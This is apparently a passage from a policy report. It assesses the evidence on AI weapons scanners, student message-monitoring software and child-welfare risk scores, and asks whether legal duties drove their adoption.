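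New York's subway trial in 2024 is one of the few cases with usable counts. In 2,749 scans, police reported 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. Precision was zero for guns and, if every knife came from an alarm, about 9% (12 ÷ 130) for weapons overall. The 9% may be too high, because police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that passengers may carry.

We can infer little about the scanner's sensitivity from the absence of guns, because the trial was so small. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 passengers had one, and a perfect scanner would then have found no more guns than a useless one.

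False alarms can also lead guards to miss real weapons. Nikita Ermolaev, a research engineer at the security-testing firm IPVM, told Insurance Journal that after 99 false alarms on laptops and binders, a guard will assume the hundredth is harmless too. Schools have tried to reduce false alarms by changing how pupils behave. At Midtown High School in Atlanta, 1,700 students typically hold their laptops in the air as they walk through the gates. This may well speed up the queue, but it makes the scanner depend on pupils' cooperation to work as intended.

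The scanners do find guns. On March 6, 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. That is a benefit even if the same machine has a poor record on knives.

Atlanta's figures are harder to interpret. The district's police chief, Ronald Applin, said that guns found at schools fell from 32 in the year before the new scanners to four so far in the 2025–26 school year. The scanners may have deterred pupils from bringing guns, or they may miss more guns than the old metal detectors did. The later figure also covers only part of a school year. To test whether deterrence explains the fall, the district could count the guns that staff found inside its schools by other means, such as tips from pupils. If that number also fell, deterrence would be much more likely.

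### What happened with the cameras

Omnilert's software was running on only some of the cameras at Antioch High School, and none of those cameras had the gun in view. The company has since recommended that schools enable the software on all eligible cameras where they can. That would fix one gap, but the software still couldn't detect a gun in a bag. The school had no traditional metal detectors, and critics of its security told Undark that such detectors would probably have found the gun.

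Omnilert's system also raised the false alarm over a bag of crisps in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with weapons drawn, then handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old student.

ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but the total includes fake ones. A school can't calculate the software's sensitivity or precision from that figure without knowing how many of the guns were real, how many guns the software missed and how many alarms were set off by other objects.

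Little published research examines AI weapons detection in schools. Undark describes a 2024 review by a team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil that started with about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapons identification. Only 13 dealt with computer-vision algorithms used in schools and other public places, and the team noted a lack of studies of specific educational settings.

### The case for screening

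Students from Apalachee made the most direct argument for Georgia's bill. "That rifle would have never reached our hallways," said Daria Lezczynska, a junior at the school. Students also told senators that the AI detection systems installed since the shooting made them feel safe coming to school. Efstration argued that schools deserve the same protection as courthouses, which screen visitors even though people there may still be at risk in other ways.

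A rifle is a large metal object, so either kind of scanner, if well staffed, would have had a good chance of finding it. The students' argument therefore supports screening more than it supports AI. Their sense of safety matters in its own right, especially at a school where four people died, but it isn't evidence that the machines work, because students would feel just as safe with a broken scanner they trusted.

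The comparison with courthouses depends on staffing. Kenneth Trump, the school-safety consultant, told Blad that schools, unlike airports, don't have secure areas where the equipment runs from opening to closing. In April 2024 a student in Dallas walked through metal detectors at his school and later shot a classmate; school police blamed human error. A year later another student shot and wounded four people at the same school after a classmate let him in through a locked side door. Better software at the front entrance would not have stopped the second attack, and might not have stopped the first.

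Conventional screening can also fail in hospitals. In April 2026, a suspect whom police had brought to a Chicago hospital allegedly shot two officers in the emergency room, killing one. The hospital said he had been "wanded" on admission, according to Facilities Dive. Either the wand missed the gun or he got it some other way. AI scanners can be worth buying without being perfect, but if they cost more than a metal detector or a guard with a wand, they should work better.

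Some critics doubt that schools should spend money on screening. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Undark that detection systems take resources from measures that might work better and make pupils feel watched. Undark also cites 2022 research by a team from Johns Hopkins and Washington University in St. Louis, which found that schools with more surveillance, including metal detectors, tended to have lower maths scores and send fewer pupils to college. This association doesn't show that surveillance caused the worse results, because schools that install more security may differ in other ways that affect them.

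### Did the duties cause the purchases?

For schools, the answer is mostly no. Georgia could have become the first state to require a daily weapons check on every pupil, Insurance Journal reported in March 2026. By then the number of schools with Evolv's scanners had nearly doubled since the FTC's complaint in late 2024.

Atlanta's school district bought its new systems in 2021, for more than $4 million, to replace its metal detectors. Applin said the old ones were "too cumbersome" and that officials wanted pupils to get through more quickly. The district could already show that it screened pupils, so compliance doesn't explain the upgrade well.

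A traditional metal detector is a one-time purchase of a few hundred dollars to $10,000, according to Undark, while an Evolv sensor can cost tens of thousands and needs regular software updates. A school that only wanted to satisfy an inspector would choose the metal detector. Schools might pay more for an AI scanner if they believed it would shorten queues or need fewer staff, which are among the claims the FTC challenged.

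Security duties could still have influenced purchases if school boards saw the requirement to keep a safety plan as a reason to buy a scanner. Grants with terms tailored to ZeroEyes probably had more influence on which camera software schools chose.

Sellers can also use a proposed mandate in their marketing, whether or not it passes. After House Bill 1023 failed, the scanner company Xtract One told districts in *Georgia's School Safety Funding Is Available Regardless of Failed Legislation* that existing state grants could still pay for detectors. It said the bill had started conversations in school board meetings that were still going on. If that is true, the debate over the mandate increased demand even though the bill failed.

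California's hospitals are much more likely to be buying detectors because of a law. In *Understanding California AB 2975*, Xtract One warns that hospitals that wait until spring 2027 will face equipment shortages and rushed installations. A marketing manager at CEIA USA, which makes metal detectors, wrote that health systems operating in several states were already aligning their purchasing with the law. Both companies profit when hospitals feel urgency, but hospitals do have reason to buy early. Researchers should therefore count purchases from September 2024, when the governor signed the bill, rather than from the 2027 deadline.

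The law lets small and rural hospitals use wands instead of walk-through devices, so comparing them with other hospitals is one way to measure its effect. If walk-through devices spread much faster among the hospitals that must have them, the duty probably caused most of the difference. But rural hospitals also have less money and fewer visitors, so the comparison would be most convincing among hospitals just above and below the size limit. It would also need to count AI scanners separately from metal detectors, since the law may cause a hospital to buy a detector but not to choose AI.

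The same hospitals could help show whether the AI is worth its price. An independent tester could carry identical dummy guns and knives through metal detectors at some entrances and AI scanners at others, and record what each missed, how many harmless visitors it stopped and how many staff it needed. Cal/OSHA could require such a test before it adds a device to its list.

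## Do AI systems that scan students' messages for threats and self-harm work?

American schools that take federal discounts on internet access have to monitor what pupils do online, but Congress never defined "monitor". The duty comes from the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) of December 2000. The discounts come through E-Rate, a programme of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026) lists the Act's conditions. Schools and libraries must run a filter that blocks obscene images, child pornography and, when minors are using the computer, images harmful to minors. They must also adopt an internet safety policy after a public meeting. Schools, but not libraries, must monitor minors' online activities and teach them how to behave online.

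The filter requirement comes close to requiring schools to use a product. The monitoring requirement doesn't specify a method, so a teacher walking around the computer room might satisfy it. Neither requirement mentions suicide or self-harm. But the safety policy must cover minors' safety in email and chat rooms, which a cautious administrator could take as a reason to scan messages.

Some members of Congress seem to have expected teachers to do the monitoring that the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) quotes a statement from the debate about adults "looking over [a student's] shoulder", and points out that companies developed software for scanning students' messages long after the Act passed. The FCC (2025) has also told schools in a guide that CIPA does not require them to track anyone's internet use, but the guide does not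 explain what "monitor" does mean.

District staff often understood the duty differently. CDT's interviews with school technology leaders for a 2021 study found a common belief that CIPA required monitoring software, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). One district said it needed "a lot of granular control so that we would comply with CIPA." Staff also thought the software was needed to comply with FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of student records, which suggests that some of them had little legal advice. CDT campaigns against this kind of monitoring, and its interviews can't show how many districts share the belief. But they are good evidence that some purchases belong in grade three, where buyers read a vague duty as requiring the technology.

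Senators Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey asked the federal government in March 2022 to clarify what monitoring means (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Markey Investigation Finds That EdTech Student Surveillance Platforms Need Urgent Federal*, 2022). CDT sent the FCC a similar request that June. The FCC had still not settled the matter in June 2026, when it asked the public what "monitoring the online activities of minors" means and what privacy problems it raises. Comments were due on October 13 and replies on November 12, according to Jolley's *The E-rate Review Comment Window Is Open* (2026), which stresses that the FCC had adopted no new rules.

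CIPA alone can't explain the market's growth, because the law hardly changed while sales rose. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, a 2025 study of monitoring companies' websites, cites evidence that school purchases have increased every year since 2013. Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024), in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, attribute schools' interest to the youth suicide crisis and to a shortage of money and mental-health staff. Both explanations may be right. A school might buy a monitoring product because of CIPA and choose one that looks for signs of distress because counsellors are scarce.

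Comparing schools that take E-Rate discounts with similar schools that don't would help separate the two. The FCC may create a better test. It has asked whether to narrow E-Rate, and whether schools would keep their safety measures if CIPA no longer applied to them. If some schools lost the discounts but kept renewing their scanning contracts, the CIPA duty was probably not their main reason for having them.

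### The duty to assess threats

Some states also require schools to have a team that assesses threats made by students. In Washington State, every district must have a formal process in which staff from several disciplines decide whether a threat is credible and likely to be carried out (Washington State House of Representatives, *Bill Analysis SSB 5956*, 2026). The student's behaviour, not their demographics or personal characteristics, must prompt the assessment. The team plans an intervention if the student needs one, and the school can't suspend or expel anyone solely because of the assessment.

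The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed a widely used version of the procedure. The school's team interviews the student and any witnesses, and tries to work out whether the student meant the threat. An angry outburst may need only an explanation and an apology. If the student seems serious, the team warns the intended victims, arranges supervision and a mental-health assessment, and writes a safety plan.

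There is reasonable evidence that this procedure changes how schools treat students. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 Virginia schools either to use the guidelines or to continue as before, and compared what happened to 201 students who made threats. Students at schools assigned to use the guidelines were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show whether the procedure prevents attacks.

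Researchers have also reviewed more than 23,000 threat assessments from Florida schools and found that few of the threats led to violence. This suggests that teams seldom send a student back to class who then commits serious violence. But it is weak evidence that the teams prevented violence, because most students who make threats would never have carried them out. To show prevention, researchers would need to compare these cases with similar threats that no team assessed.

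None of this evidence about threat assessment applies to software that scans messages, although companies such as Navigate360 sell schools systems for both. The teams in the Virginia trial dealt with threats that somebody had noticed and thought worth reporting. A scanner also sends teams jokes, song lyrics and homework, and a team that handles five cases a month well might do much worse with fifty.

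### How a message becomes an alert

Bark, Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly are among the best-known sellers of these systems. Their products run in the background on school accounts and devices, and most pupils never notice them. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a 2021 study based on Bark's data, reports that Bark scans emails, documents, chats, web searches, images and video in English and Spanish for signs of self-harm, bullying, online predators and threats of violence.

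Suppose a pupil types "I can't do this any more" into a shared document at ten in the evening. The software compares the phrase and its context with patterns linked to distress. If it flags the document, some companies pass it to a human moderator, who can dismiss it or send it to a contact at the school. When the danger looks immediate, the company may phone instead. A law professor told the University of Virginia's news service that alerts usually come after school hours and at weekends, so police officers get the call.

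Many products may lack human review. Of the 14 companies in the 2025 website study, ten advertised AI for flagging content, but only six mentioned human review. Four said they produced risk scores for individual students. A company's website may not accurately describe how its product works, but a company that employs reviewers has good reason to advertise them.

Moderators can dismiss obvious false alarms, such as an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*, but they don't know the pupils. A teacher might recognise at once that an apparent threat is how two friends always talk to each other.

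### What the alerts amount to

*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a 2025 news investigation reposted by Value the Markets, gives figures for Vancouver, Washington, whose schools use Gaggle. In the year to October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about one in four. Students there may be more troubled, or they may write more fiction and poetry that triggers alerts.

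The Associated Press (2025) obtained figures on Gaggle's accuracy in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. If the officials were right, a little over a third of the flags were for real issues.

A precision of one third is much better than that of a typical weapons scanner, but the comparison makes the software look better than it is, because distress is much more common than guns. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If a school picked students at random, about 20% of them would have done so. A vendor could therefore report hundreds of alerts about students who were struggling, even if its software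 did no better than chance. School attacks are so rare that nearly every alert about a planned attack will be false.

Nobody knows how many students in danger these products miss. Paige and colleagues wrote in the full version of their commentary, published by TIME, that studies had not looked at students at risk of suicide whom the software failed to flag. There could be many, because Bark's data leave out personal devices and a student who knows the school is watching can use a phone instead. In CDT's 2021 research, 60% of students said they didn't share their true thoughts online because they knew someone was monitoring them. If the students with the most to hide are also the most likely to move elsewhere, as they may be, the software will miss the people it is meant to find.

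Researchers would not have to wait for deaths to estimate the share of self-harm cases the software misses. With families' consent, they could take students who had gone to hospital after harming themselves and check how many had set off an alert in the month before. They would also need to count the other students who had set off alerts, because software could catch every case by flagging everyone.

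The 2021 study of Bark's data linked pupils' earlier online activity to later suicide-related behaviour, which it identified from Bark's own most serious alerts. Pupils who attempted suicide without writing about it on a school account would not have counted as cases. The study can help researchers understand which online warning signs tend to come before a serious alert, but it can't show how often Bark's alerts are right.

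### What RAND found, and what is still missing

Independent reviewers have found little evidence on whether these systems work. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found no independent evidence that the products accurately identify students who are considering suicide or self-harm, according to *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021). In 2023 the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The journal version of its report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), says that understanding of how the programmes work is limited. RAND still considered the tools potentially useful for preventing suicide, according to the education news site K-12 Dive.

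Critics who cite RAND's finding against the software should accept that RAND also found little evidence of harm. Paige and colleagues also found that nobody documents what schools and police do after an alert or what happens to the student. Without that record, a district can't tell whether an alert led to therapy, a suspension or nothing.

The Independent reported that the 2025 investigation still found no independent research showing that the software measurably lowers suicide rates or reduces violence.

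A single district could not produce such research because suicide is too rare. Roughly seven in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year. A study would need to follow about five million pupils with the software and five million without it for a year to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in suicides. Bark alone covered more than five million children by 2021, enough for the first group. Researchers could compare death records in districts before and after they switched the software on, using districts that adopted it later as the comparison. Hospital visits for self-harm are much more common than deaths, so a study of those could be far smaller. The companies already have records of when each district started using the software and could publish them now.

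### Gaggle's count of lives saved

The 74, an education news site, reported in 2021 that Gaggle claimed to have saved more than 1,400 young lives in the 2020–21 school year. Gaggle issued more than 235,000 alerts about self-harm and violence that year, according to District Administration, so its claim amounts to one life saved for roughly every 168 alerts.

Outsiders can't check the company's claim about how many lives it has saved, because even a counsellor who meets a pupil after an alert can't know what would have happened without the meeting. The company also decides which cases to count and has an interest in reporting a large number.

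The total is also implausible if it means deaths prevented. Gaggle monitored about five million pupils at the time, roughly a tenth of those in American public schools. Around 3,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, which suggests about 300 deaths among Gaggle's pupils. The company can't have prevented 1,400 unless those pupils were at several times the usual risk. It may have been counting pupils who seemed to be in serious danger and got help. That number would be worth knowing, but Gaggle should call it something else.

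### When an alert goes wrong

A false alarm can get a pupil arrested. The Associated Press reported that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle's monitoring software flagged an offensive joke she made while chatting with classmates. She spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used its software as intended, and that he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

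Patterson has a point, because the software only produced an alert. Tennessee requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, and that duty helped turn the alert into an arrest. But the software found a remark that no adult would otherwise have seen. A school that must report every threat it knows about takes on a new risk when it buys a product that finds more of them.

In a survey that Warren and Markey cited, 43% of teachers said their schools also used monitoring to identify violations of discipline policy. None of the four companies the senators contacted had analysed its product for bias, even though researchers have found that algorithms are more likely to flag language used by people of colour and LGBTQ+ students. This research doesn't prove that the four companies' products are biased.

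### Why schools keep the software

Counsellors who like the software often care less about its accuracy than its critics do. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at Skyview High School in Vancouver, said an alert gives her "the opportunity to meet with a student I maybe haven't met before". School officials there argue that even a false alarm is worth following up. That is sensible if a false alarm leads to a friendly chat and the pupil doesn't mind, but not if the police make the first visit.

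The software is also inexpensive. Vancouver's 2024 contract with Gaggle cost about $328,000 for three school years, or roughly $5 per pupil per year. The investigation compared this with the cost of one more counsellor. In a district of about 22,000 pupils, that counsellor could spend about four minutes a year with each of them, so it isn't obvious that the district would do better by cancelling the contract to hire one. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* notes that schools may also be able to get federal grants for the software.

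But the software only helps if somebody has time to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, said in an interview quoted by The Independent that extra alerts won't do more to prevent suicide in a school with too few counsellors. If each of Vancouver's 2,200 flagged students needed just one hour with a counsellor, that would be more hours than one full-time counsellor works in a year. Schools with few counsellors therefore have the strongest reason to buy the software but are the least able to use it well.

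In CDT's 2021 polls, 62% of parents and 66% of teachers said the benefits of monitoring students outweighed the privacy concerns. Approval is a poor measure of whether the software works, since parents hear about the alerts but not about the students it missed. By 2024, 88% of teachers told CDT that their school tracked students' online activity in some way, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That figure includes simple web filters and screen-viewing software, so it overstates how many schools scan for self-harm.

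### Washington and Utah

In Washington State, a 2026 bill, Senate Bill 5956, would have barred schools from suspending or expelling a student, or referring one to the police, based solely on a software prediction. It would also have barred them from using software as the "sole or determinative basis" for a score of how likely a student was to become violent, or keeping watchlists based wholly on such software.

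The bill passed the Senate 35 to 13 on February 10, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026). It had a House committee hearing eight days later but never became law. BillTrack50's *WA SB5956* (2026) shows that it returned to the Senate Rules Committee on March 12 and lists it as dead.

The bill would have allowed most message scanning to continue. A school could still have used software to assess a student's "level of concern" if the purpose was to offer support, and could have acted on an alert once a person had investigated it. These exceptions would have protected the use that Vancouver's counsellors value, but a hurried administrator could have satisfied the human-review rule by agreeing with whatever the software suggested.

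The bill's restriction on telling the police might have caused trouble. Unless another law required disclosure, schools could have given police information from monitoring software only when serious physical harm was imminent on school grounds or at a school event. A suicide threat that a pupil typed at home at night would not seem to qualify, even though a quick visit might matter most then. The bill also would not have required vendors to show that their products work. Its closest provision asked the state's school directors' association for a model policy with questions for evaluating vendors, but earlier research on checklists suggests that staff without technical knowledge would struggle to judge the answers.

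Utah's legislators took nearly the opposite approach and sought to share more information about students. The Utah Legislature's *School Safety Modifications* (2026), or SB 51, creates a statewide flag for students who have made threats, starting July 1, 2026. A threat assessment team considers how specific and plausible the threat is, whether the student has the means to carry it out, and the student's history of concerning behaviour. If the team finds the threat credible, the school must flag the student's record, and authorised staff in other districts can see the flag. This could help when a dangerous student changes schools, since the new school might otherwise not know about the threat.

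SB 51 doesn't mention AI or require schools to scan messages. People decide whether a threat is credible, and some evidence supports that part of the process. But the bill requires the assessment team to include a mental-health professional only "if available", and provides no money to hire one. A scanner's alert could also start an assessment or count towards a student's history of concerning behaviour. The alert could then follow the student to another district, when the school would once have forgotten it by the summer.

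The bill's wording increases this risk. It joins several grounds for a flag with "or", so a literal reading would allow a flag for a threat involving weapons whether or not the team found it credible. The new section sets no expiration date for flags and gives families no specific way to contest one, though the state board may write further rules. Staff who share information under the procedures get legal immunity and a presumption of good faith, so they have more reason to flag a doubtful case than to leave it out.

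Every October, Utah's state board must report to legislators on how well the system works, including combined figures on "threat prevention outcomes". Washington's bill had no such requirement. If Utah's board also recorded whether each case began with a person or a software alert, and how many of each kind the teams found credible, the state could produce some of the first statewide evidence on whether the scanners help.

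## Do child-welfare risk scores work, and does any law require them?

Child-protection agencies have better evidence about some of their software than schools have about theirs, including a randomised trial in which fewer children went to hospital with injuries. But a program in Illinois failed, rating 369 children as having a 100% chance of death or serious injury before the state dropped it. The law requires agencies to respond to reports of abuse but seems to leave the method largely to them, so it doesn't explain well why they chose predictive software.

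### From a phone call to an investigation

The United States has about four million reports of suspected child abuse or neglect a year, involving roughly a tenth of the country's children (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Most come from teachers, doctors, police officers and others whom the law requires to report their suspicions. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and staff then decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator. They screen in about half of all reports. If they screen a report out, the family may never learn of it.

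Staff have to decide quickly and with little information. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a team of about six social workers meets the next weekday morning, reads out the allegation, looks up the family's history and agrees on a response. Software uses the family's past records to give each child a risk score from 1 to 20, which the team can weigh alongside the allegation. If the team screens the report in, an investigator who doesn't have the score visits the home. In the most serious cases, the child goes into foster care.

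### What the law requires

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, and gives the investigator 60 days to finish (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Staff can choose whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect.

In Colorado, an agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and it should not investigate an allegation that wouldn't count as abuse or neglect under state law, even if the family has a long record. The county's software doesn't use the new allegation to calculate its score, so an agency that relied on the score alone would sometimes break the law.

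Agencies can meet these duties without a predictive model. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania relied on professional judgement until 2016. Many other agencies use Structured Decision Making, a checklist that adds and subtracts points according to a worker's answers. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the most common system.

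There is very probably no federal requirement that child-welfare agencies use a predictive model, because nearly every agency would be violating it. Only a handful had adopted one by December 2025, according to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* States could still require one by law, and a state agency can impose a tool on its local offices without a statute.

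### Federal encouragement

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child welfare, to expand states' use of technology, including predictive analytics. In a brief published on March 5, 2026, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, ACF argued that predictive models are more accurate and consistent than manual checklists and need far less work. It also expected them to save workers time. But in Colorado, where teams still had to read each family's history, Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how long a decision took.

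On May 28, ACF (2026) followed the brief with an offer of $6 million for pilot projects. Twenty jurisdictions applied and ten won about $600,000 each, as StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported in August. The winners are eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Their pilots last three years and must include staff training and an evaluation of the results. Any state, with or without a grant, can also ask the federal government to pay half of certain spending on predictive models.

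This campaign came about a decade after the purchases in Illinois and Allegheny County, so it can't explain them. Those purchases belong in grade five, where the legal duty is only background. The new pilots are closer to grade two, because an agency gets the money only if it uses this kind of technology. But ACF has not tailored its terms to one company's product, and agencies can also build their own models.

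Even so, a voluntary programme can sound mandatory. The Indiana Department of Child Services' announcement, *DCS to receive grant from ACF to advance the use of predictive* (2026), described the grant as supporting ACF's "directive", but the president had given that directive to ACF, not to Indiana.

### Illinois and the 100% scores

George Sheldon took over the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services in 2015, after a series of child deaths, and promised reforms. A $366,000 program called Rapid Safety Feedback was central to these reforms, according to Jackson and Marx (2017), in *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*. Illinois got the program from Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. Eckerd had developed it in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the nonprofit ran child-welfare services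 under a $65 million annual contract. Eckerd told Illinois that its accomplishments there were "remarkable", according to Chicago Tribune reporting quoted by Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program*.

Sheldon had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida, and Illinois awarded the contract without competitive bidding. *OEIG Slams DCFS and Former Director George Sheldon* (Kraft and Allen, 2017) reported that state inspectors later concluded the department had committed mismanagement by processing no-bid contracts as grants. A reader of Miller's blog posted a Tribune passage that applied this finding to the Eckerd deal and added that nobody could tell whether a local company would have charged less. Rival bidders would also have had a reason to ask how well Eckerd's product worked.

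While the program was running, Morisy (2016) filed a public-records request, *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, for any study of the software's accuracy. The department sent a response letter and two contracts but no separate study. This doesn't prove that none existed, but the department would have had good reason to release a favorable one.

The software gave each child named in an abuse report a score from 1 to 100, which the department publicly described as the child's risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years. Its alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. More than 4,100 children received a probability of 90% or higher, and 369 of them, all under nine, received 100%.

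Meanwhile, some children died without the software rating them as high risk. Semaj Crosby was 17 months old when she was found dead in her home in April 2017, after at least ten abuse investigations. The Chronicle of Social Change names a second child under two, Itachi Boyle, whose death the software also failed to predict. In December the department's new director, Beverly Walker, ended the program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

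Taken literally, the percentages meant that at least about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would be killed or severely injured within two years. Eckerd Connects said in its *Response to Chicago Tribune story* that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe harm, and did not predict that the child would suffer either. The nonprofit admitted that the wording on the state's portal was confusing. It also said that the 4,100 were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed.

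Eckerd could be right that the scores were useful, because a score can rank children well even if its percentages are absurd. Suppose that one in 200 of those 150,000 cases, or 750, ended in severe harm, and that half of the 750 were among the 4,100 with the highest scores. Only 9% of the high-scoring cases would then have ended in severe harm, so a "90%" label would be badly wrong. But the group's risk would still be 18 times the average, and a supervisor with time to review only 4,100 files would have good reason to choose those. Eckerd's reply didn't include the count that would show whether anything like this happened in Illinois.

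The two missed deaths also don't show whether Rapid Safety Feedback ranked children accurately, so its rankings were unproven in Illinois. Walker still had good reason to stop paying for it, because it was flooding her staff with alerts and nobody had shown that it protected anyone.

Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) blamed both sides for the failure. The state's data contained errors and gaps, and its rules required the department to erase allegations that investigators had judged unfounded. In the software's data, a child with several such investigations might have looked the same as a child nobody had reported. This could explain why someone with ten investigations did not get a high score. The alerts also went to front-line caseworkers who had no training in the system, although Eckerd recommended that experienced specialists handle them.

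The Illinois department discovered the problem of erased records only after the model was in use. A trial run on old cases would probably have exposed it before any caseworker saw an alert. The department then considered asking legislators to let it keep records of unproven allegations, according to the Associated Press (2017). That change would affect families even if the state never bought another model.

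### What Allegheny's tool predicts

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. University researchers such as Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein developed it for the county. The tool uses linked county records, including a family's history with child protection, the courts and behavioural-health services. Screeners use the score only for reports they may lawfully screen out.

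The tool's highest scores make investigation the default, which a supervisor can override. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that the tool's default recommendation for families with a score below 11 and no child under 12 is to screen them out, and that the screener can override this without a supervisor's approval.

The tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, so a high score doesn't directly measure the danger of abuse. Foster care placement is a *proxy outcome*, an event that researchers can count and that stands in for the one they care about. Agencies record every removal, but much abuse goes unnoticed.

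But a removal is also a decision by officials. The data treat a child as safe if nobody discovers the abuse, and as in danger if officials remove the child because the parents couldn't find stable housing. The second error may be common. StateScoop cites a United Nations report that found that more than 75% of American removals follow allegations of neglect, and that these allegations often arise from poverty.

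A proxy can also hide bias. If officials had removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, the model would tend to give Black children higher scores for the same danger. Its predictions would still look accurate as long as officials kept doing so.

Researchers can check for this by comparing scores with events that child-protection officials don't control. Grimon and Mills did so for the Colorado model, which was also trained to predict removal. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across the racial and income groups in the study. The score therefore contains information about harm as well as removal.

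The scores give limited information about which children will be removed from home. Given one child who was later removed and one who wasn't, the Colorado model scores the removed child higher about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for Allegheny's tool was 72%. In Colorado, a child with a score of 15 has a 14% chance of removal within two years. A child with the highest score, 20, has a 48% chance, and so is still slightly more likely to stay at home. Illinois, by contrast, told its caseworkers that 369 children were certain to suffer serious harm.

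### Did the tool widen racial gaps or narrow them?

Allegheny County arranged an outside evaluation before it began using the tool. It invited bids in December 2015 and hired a Stanford University team early the next year, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The team's report, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County’s Child* (2019), counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Child Welfare Monitor reports that the tool brought a "moderate" improvement by these measures. Both measures are also proxies, and the first depends on what the same agency decides to do next.

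People have argued more about race than about the scores' accuracy. A summary of the second Stanford evaluation, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reports that differences in outcomes between racial groups shrank after the county introduced the tool. The county changed other policies at the same time, so the tool may not be the only cause.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. That gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To rule out other causes of the change in removals, they used the abuse reports that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate regardless of score. The tool couldn't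 affect those decisions, so a general shift in how officials treated Black families should have appeared there too. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote the study with Rittenhouse, so it is less independent than the Stanford work.

Logan Stapleton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families" and that the county's claims about accuracy and disparity were misleading. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research that found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

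These findings can be reconciled because they come from different comparisons. The research on overrides compares workers who have the tool with the tool acting alone, though the county never intended it to act alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with workers before they had it. Workers using a score can be fairer than the score alone and fairer than they were without it. If so, a county that ordered its staff to follow the score more closely could lose some of the benefit.

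Other objections would stand even if everyone agreed on the numbers. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* criticises the use of criminal and behavioural-health records and argues that families have no way to escape their pasts when the tool relies on facts they can't change. The Associated Press found that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, so they can't tell whether a mistaken record led to an investigation.

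The Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising the county's tool in 2023 (Route Fifty, *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*). The county answered that the evidence pointed to smaller racial gaps and that its staff make the final decisions. Three years later, the federal government, through ACF, was paying other agencies to try similar models.

### The Colorado trial

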